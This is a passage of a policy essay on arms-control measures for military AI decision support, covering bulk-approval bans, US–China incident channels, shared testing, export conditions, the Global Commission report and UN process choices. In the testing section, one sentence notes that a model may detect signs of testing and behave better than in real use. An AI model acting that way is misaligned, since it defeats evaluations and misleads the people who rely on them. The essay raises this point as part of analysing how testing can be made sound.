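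A ban on approving targets in bulk looks more promising. Officers would have to assess every target on a list before approving the list. Logs would reveal many breaches, since an officer who approved 200 targets in one minute could not easily claim to have assessed each one. Commanders might object to losing some speed, but a government that already says people decide on every strike would find it awkward to oppose the ban in public.

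Very few outsiders could verify a rule that one warning channel in nuclear command must work without AI, so the rule's value would depend on nuclear-armed states seeing a false warning as a danger to themselves. If they do, their situation is closer to the one in which the payoff from adopting alone is below 3, and they have a reason to comply even without inspectors.

### Incident notices and hotlines

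Incident notices and hotlines address the risk that a malfunction will look like an attack. Fujimoto and Benz warn that AI makes an accident harder to explain to a rival, because engineers may be unable to show why a model failed or guarantee that it will not fail again.

The best-known precedent is the Incidents at Sea agreement, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1972 after years of their ships harassing and sometimes hitting each other. It required captains to stay clear of the other side's formations and banned mock attacks, such as aiming guns or missile launchers at the other side's ships. The two navies also had to announce dangerous activities in advance, and their officers met regularly to review complaints. The agreement did not limit the size of either fleet or involve inspectors. Accidents still happened, including a 1984 collision between a Soviet submarine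 and the aircraft carrier *Kitty Hawk*, but the agreement remained in force through some of the worst years of the Cold War.

It could work without inspectors partly because both crews could see a breach. An equivalent for AI should therefore regulate behavior that the other side can observe. For example, radar operators can check a rule that drones must stay ten kilometers from their ships, but they have no way to know whether an officer approved each reconnaissance flight. The distance rule also applies equally whether a person or an AI agent picked the route.

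States could also announce large exercises in advance, so that a rival's analysts and software are less likely to mistake one for an invasion. Under a 1986 agreement signed in Stockholm, European states, the United States and Canada gave 42 days' notice of large exercises and accepted some inspections. But states can use such announcements to deceive. Before the 2022 invasion, Russia described part of its buildup around Ukraine as exercises. A system that automatically lowered its estimate of the threat after receiving a notice would be easy to fool.

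The United States and China have begun work on a channel for AI incidents, which they announced in September 2026 along with an agreement to hold regular talks. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) sets the two governments' nearly identical announcements side by side. In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the purpose was to alert each other to serious incidents and prevent "a misunderstanding between our two systems," according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The announcements refer only to AI incidents in general, so it is unclear whether the channel covers military decision support.

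It is also unclear whether anyone would use such a line. The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* points to mistrust, competition and the absence of private companies from the arrangement. Other US–Chinese lines have a poor record. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defense minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, argue that the two governments need a habit of talking before a crisis. Monthly test calls and a yearly meeting of officers, like those the two navies held, would be an easy way to form that habit.

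A useful notice would tell the rival what happened, whether a person had approved it, and whether the force had switched the system off. The rival could partly check the last point by watching whether the activity stopped. A government could blame software for a deliberate probe, but the excuse would become less believable each time. Armed forces will dislike admitting faults to an adversary. Still, the United States, which rejects UN rules on AI, has agreed to an incident channel with China, which suggests notification is among the easier measures to obtain.

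### Shared tests and audits

Shared tests address faulty software and inattentive reviewers. An army acting alone will struggle to build good tests because it needs many cases in which the correct answer is known. If a system makes no mistakes in 300 representative cases, testers can be about 95 percent confident that its error rate is below 1 percent. To be equally confident that the rate is below 0.1 percent, they need about 3,000 cases without a mistake. Few armies have thousands of cases like Minab, but allies could pool theirs.

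They could also agree on methods without revealing results to everyone. For each test, they might have to report what share of the system's nominations were correct, what share of planted false targets the reviewers caught, and how long the reviewers had. An auditor from an allied country could then repeat a sample of the tests to check the figures. Bessent expected the United States and China to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release. He was speaking about AI generally, but his remarks suggest that even rivals can discuss methods.

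Militaries will object that test results reveal a system's weaknesses to an enemy, and that a supplier who knows the test can tune its product to pass. Keeping some test cases secret and replacing them every year would reduce such tuning. Results are also less reliable when a model can detect signs that it is being tested, because it may behave better during the test than in use.

Even an imperfect shared test would be useful. A buyer choosing between two products currently has little evidence beyond the makers' claims, and a commander who receives a nomination from an ally's system has even less.

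### Conditions on purchases and exports

Most governments will buy or license these systems rather than develop their own. In *International Cooperation and Capacity-Building as Practical Risk Reduction*, a policy brief that builds on remarks at the June exchanges in Geneva, Arguello warns that these governments may become dependent on their suppliers. Arguello recommends careful checks before signing a contract, systems that the buyer can audit, a procedure for communicating incidents, and a secure way to retire the system.

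Contracts could require a supplier to disclose test results and model changes, and to warn all its customers when any of them finds a flaw. Buyers would check compliance through audits and could withhold payment for a breach, a more immediate remedy than most international agreements offer.

Suppliers would object to disclosing trade secrets, and generals would object to the delay. A small country has little bargaining power against a company that sells to the Pentagon, but several countries that adopted the same clauses would have more. The UN's disarmament research institute, which is writing voluntary guidelines for industry, could supply a model text. ABC News reports that the institute's director, Robin Geiss, argued in October that companies' design and development decisions determine whether military AI can operate lawfully. This is a good reason to involve companies, but Geiss understates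 the buyer's role, since an army chooses how many people will check the output.

Exporting governments could also set conditions, for instance by refusing to sell targeting software to a force that keeps no logs or has a record of attacking civilians. The Arms Trade Treaty of 2013 requires its parties to consider whether exported arms might be used in serious violations of humanitarian law. But its list covers equipment such as tanks, aircraft and missiles, and does not clearly cover targeting software sold on its own.

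A software exporter has unusual power to enforce its conditions because it can withhold updates or cut off access. For the buyer, this is the dependency that Arguello warns about. A government that thinks its supplier might disable its targeting system in a war will look for another supplier, perhaps one that sets no conditions. Many developing countries would also see export conditions as another way to deny them technology. Export licenses cannot control a model that anyone can download.

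### Helping states that lack expertise

Capacity-building, which means helping governments acquire skills and institutions, attracts the least opposition. Arguello wants it to go beyond general courses and produce people who can evaluate, supervise and audit a system, respond when it fails, and shut it down. On this view, its immediate purpose is to make states less opaque and more predictable to one another, rather than to create trust where none exists.

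Donors could measure the results of the training fairly easily, for example by checking whether a force's reviewers catch planted false targets afterward. The main worry is that such programs might speed up the spread of targeting software, particularly if the companies that sell it also do the teaching. Independent instructors and a willingness to advise some governments not to buy the software would help reduce that risk.

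Capacity-building does little about the armies that already use these systems most, because those armies have experts. Its benefits would come mainly in future wars. It could also improve the negotiations, because a delegation with its own technical adviser can better judge what the major powers tell it.

### The Global Commission's recommendations

The Global Commission on Responsible AI in the Military Domain tried to combine many of these measures in one program. The Dutch government launched the commission in 2023, and former South Korean foreign minister Byung-se Yun chaired it. It published its report, *Responsible by Design*, on September 24, 2025. The commission's 18 members included Michael Horowitz, who worked on the airplane experiments, and Kenneth Payne, who ran the simulated nuclear crises, so the report's support for human judgment is not independent of that research.

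The commission presents three guiding principles, five core recommendations, and guidance for each stage of a system's life, according to HCSS, the Hague research center that served as its secretariat. Its main demand is "responsibility by design." The Australian Department of Defence (2025), one of whose officers advised the commission, explains this as building legal and ethical compliance into a system from the earliest stage of development. The duty also applies to the institutions that use the system, so an army could not meet it just by buying well-designed software.

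The commission also wants informed human decisions, testing suited to the setting where a force will use a system, and red lines on AI in nuclear decision-making. It recommends a permanent international dialogue and offers separate guidance to states, armed forces and industry.

The commission is right to emphasize early design, because retraining crews could not fully make up for problems in the Patriot's design. But better design alone would not have prevented the strike on Minab, where the error predated the software and staff cuts had weakened review. The commission's attention to institutions is therefore at least as important as its emphasis on design.

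The report's program includes no means of enforcement, and governments have acknowledged it without committing to it. The outcome text of the 2026 REAIM summit only "takes note" of the report, a diplomatic phrase that does not imply agreement. The recommendations are most likely to have an effect if buyers write them into contracts and defense ministries write them into orders.

### A UN working group

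Many states want an open-ended working group, where governments would negotiate the other measures. The group would reduce risk only indirectly, so its success would depend on what they adopted afterward. The 2026 resolution provides only for a "structured dialogue," so creating the group would require another resolution, probably in autumn 2027 at the earliest.

According to Just Security, the most realistic way forward is a group limited to specific aspects of military AI. Decision support would be a good topic for such a group because it involves concrete questions about logs, sources and review that diplomats could settle one at a time.

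The United States would probably stay out of such a process, at least under its current administration. Just Security argues that a process is universal if every state can join, even if some do not. Cyber diplomacy offers some support for this approach. The United States voted in 2018 against creating a UN working group on cyber security, then took part in it and joined the consensus on its report in 2021. A successor group set up a directory of officials whom governments can contact after a cyber incident. A similar directory for military AI would be modest but useful.

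Small delegations have reason to hesitate because recent UN groups on biological weapons, cyber security and outer space have already filled the calendar. Just Security warns of "process fatigue."

### Starting with all the major powers or with the willing

A working group would have to decide whether a single state can block its recommendations. Under a consensus rule, the major powers could join without fear of being outvoted. An agreement among them would cover the armies that use decision support most, and none of them would have to limit its use alone. Just Security suggests that a veto might make the United States and Russia more willing to engage, though a veto was not enough to secure US engagement in the Disarmament Commission.

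Negotiating by consensus usually produces a weak text. If each of the 128 parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons independently had a 99 percent chance of accepting a proposal, the chance that all would accept it would be about 28 percent. Negotiators improve the odds by removing whatever any party dislikes. After the November conference, Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute complained that states had agreed just to talk "for the 14th year" (Los Angeles Times, *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots*, 2026).

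Two powers can avoid the other 126 vetoes by making a deal between themselves, but the deal may be just as vague. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on November 19, 2026. According to Bessent, quoted in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), they agreed that no major military operation should start "without a human being involved." China's account, in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), says Xi called for AI to remain under human control but does not mention military decisions.

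Even Bessent's version would change little in a targeting cell. People launched the opening attack on Iran and approved its targets, so the attack, including the strike on Minab, would have met the standard. The meeting matters more as evidence that the two leaders will discuss military AI at all, which the United States refuses to do at the UN.

A group of willing states can move faster and accept stricter rules than talks that require consensus. In 1996, governments frustrated by the consensus talks on landmines began a separate process, and they agreed on a treaty banning anti-personnel mines a year later. More than 160 states joined, though the United States, Russia and China did not. The treaty discouraged the use and trade of mines even among some countries outside it. But in 2025 five parties that border Russia, including Finland and Poland, moved to withdraw. They were unwilling to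 go without a weapon that a dangerous neighbor had kept, a position with a payoff of 1 in the game above.

The best starting point therefore depends on the measure. Shared tests, purchase conditions and training help the states that adopt them even if rivals do nothing, so willing states can begin with these without Russia's consent or a UN vote. Incident notices and distance rules require agreement between rivals whose forces meet, but two governments are enough, and it would be a mistake to wait for the other 191 UN members.

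It is harder to tell whether a ban on approving targets in bulk would depend on rivals joining. An army that accepts the ban gives up some speed, which could put it at a disadvantage if a rival refuses. But that speed comes from skipping an assessment of civilian harm that the law already requires for each attack. Willing states could therefore adopt the ban first and present it as a way to carry out existing law. A government that refused to join would then have to explain how its officers meet the same duty when they approve 200 targets at once.
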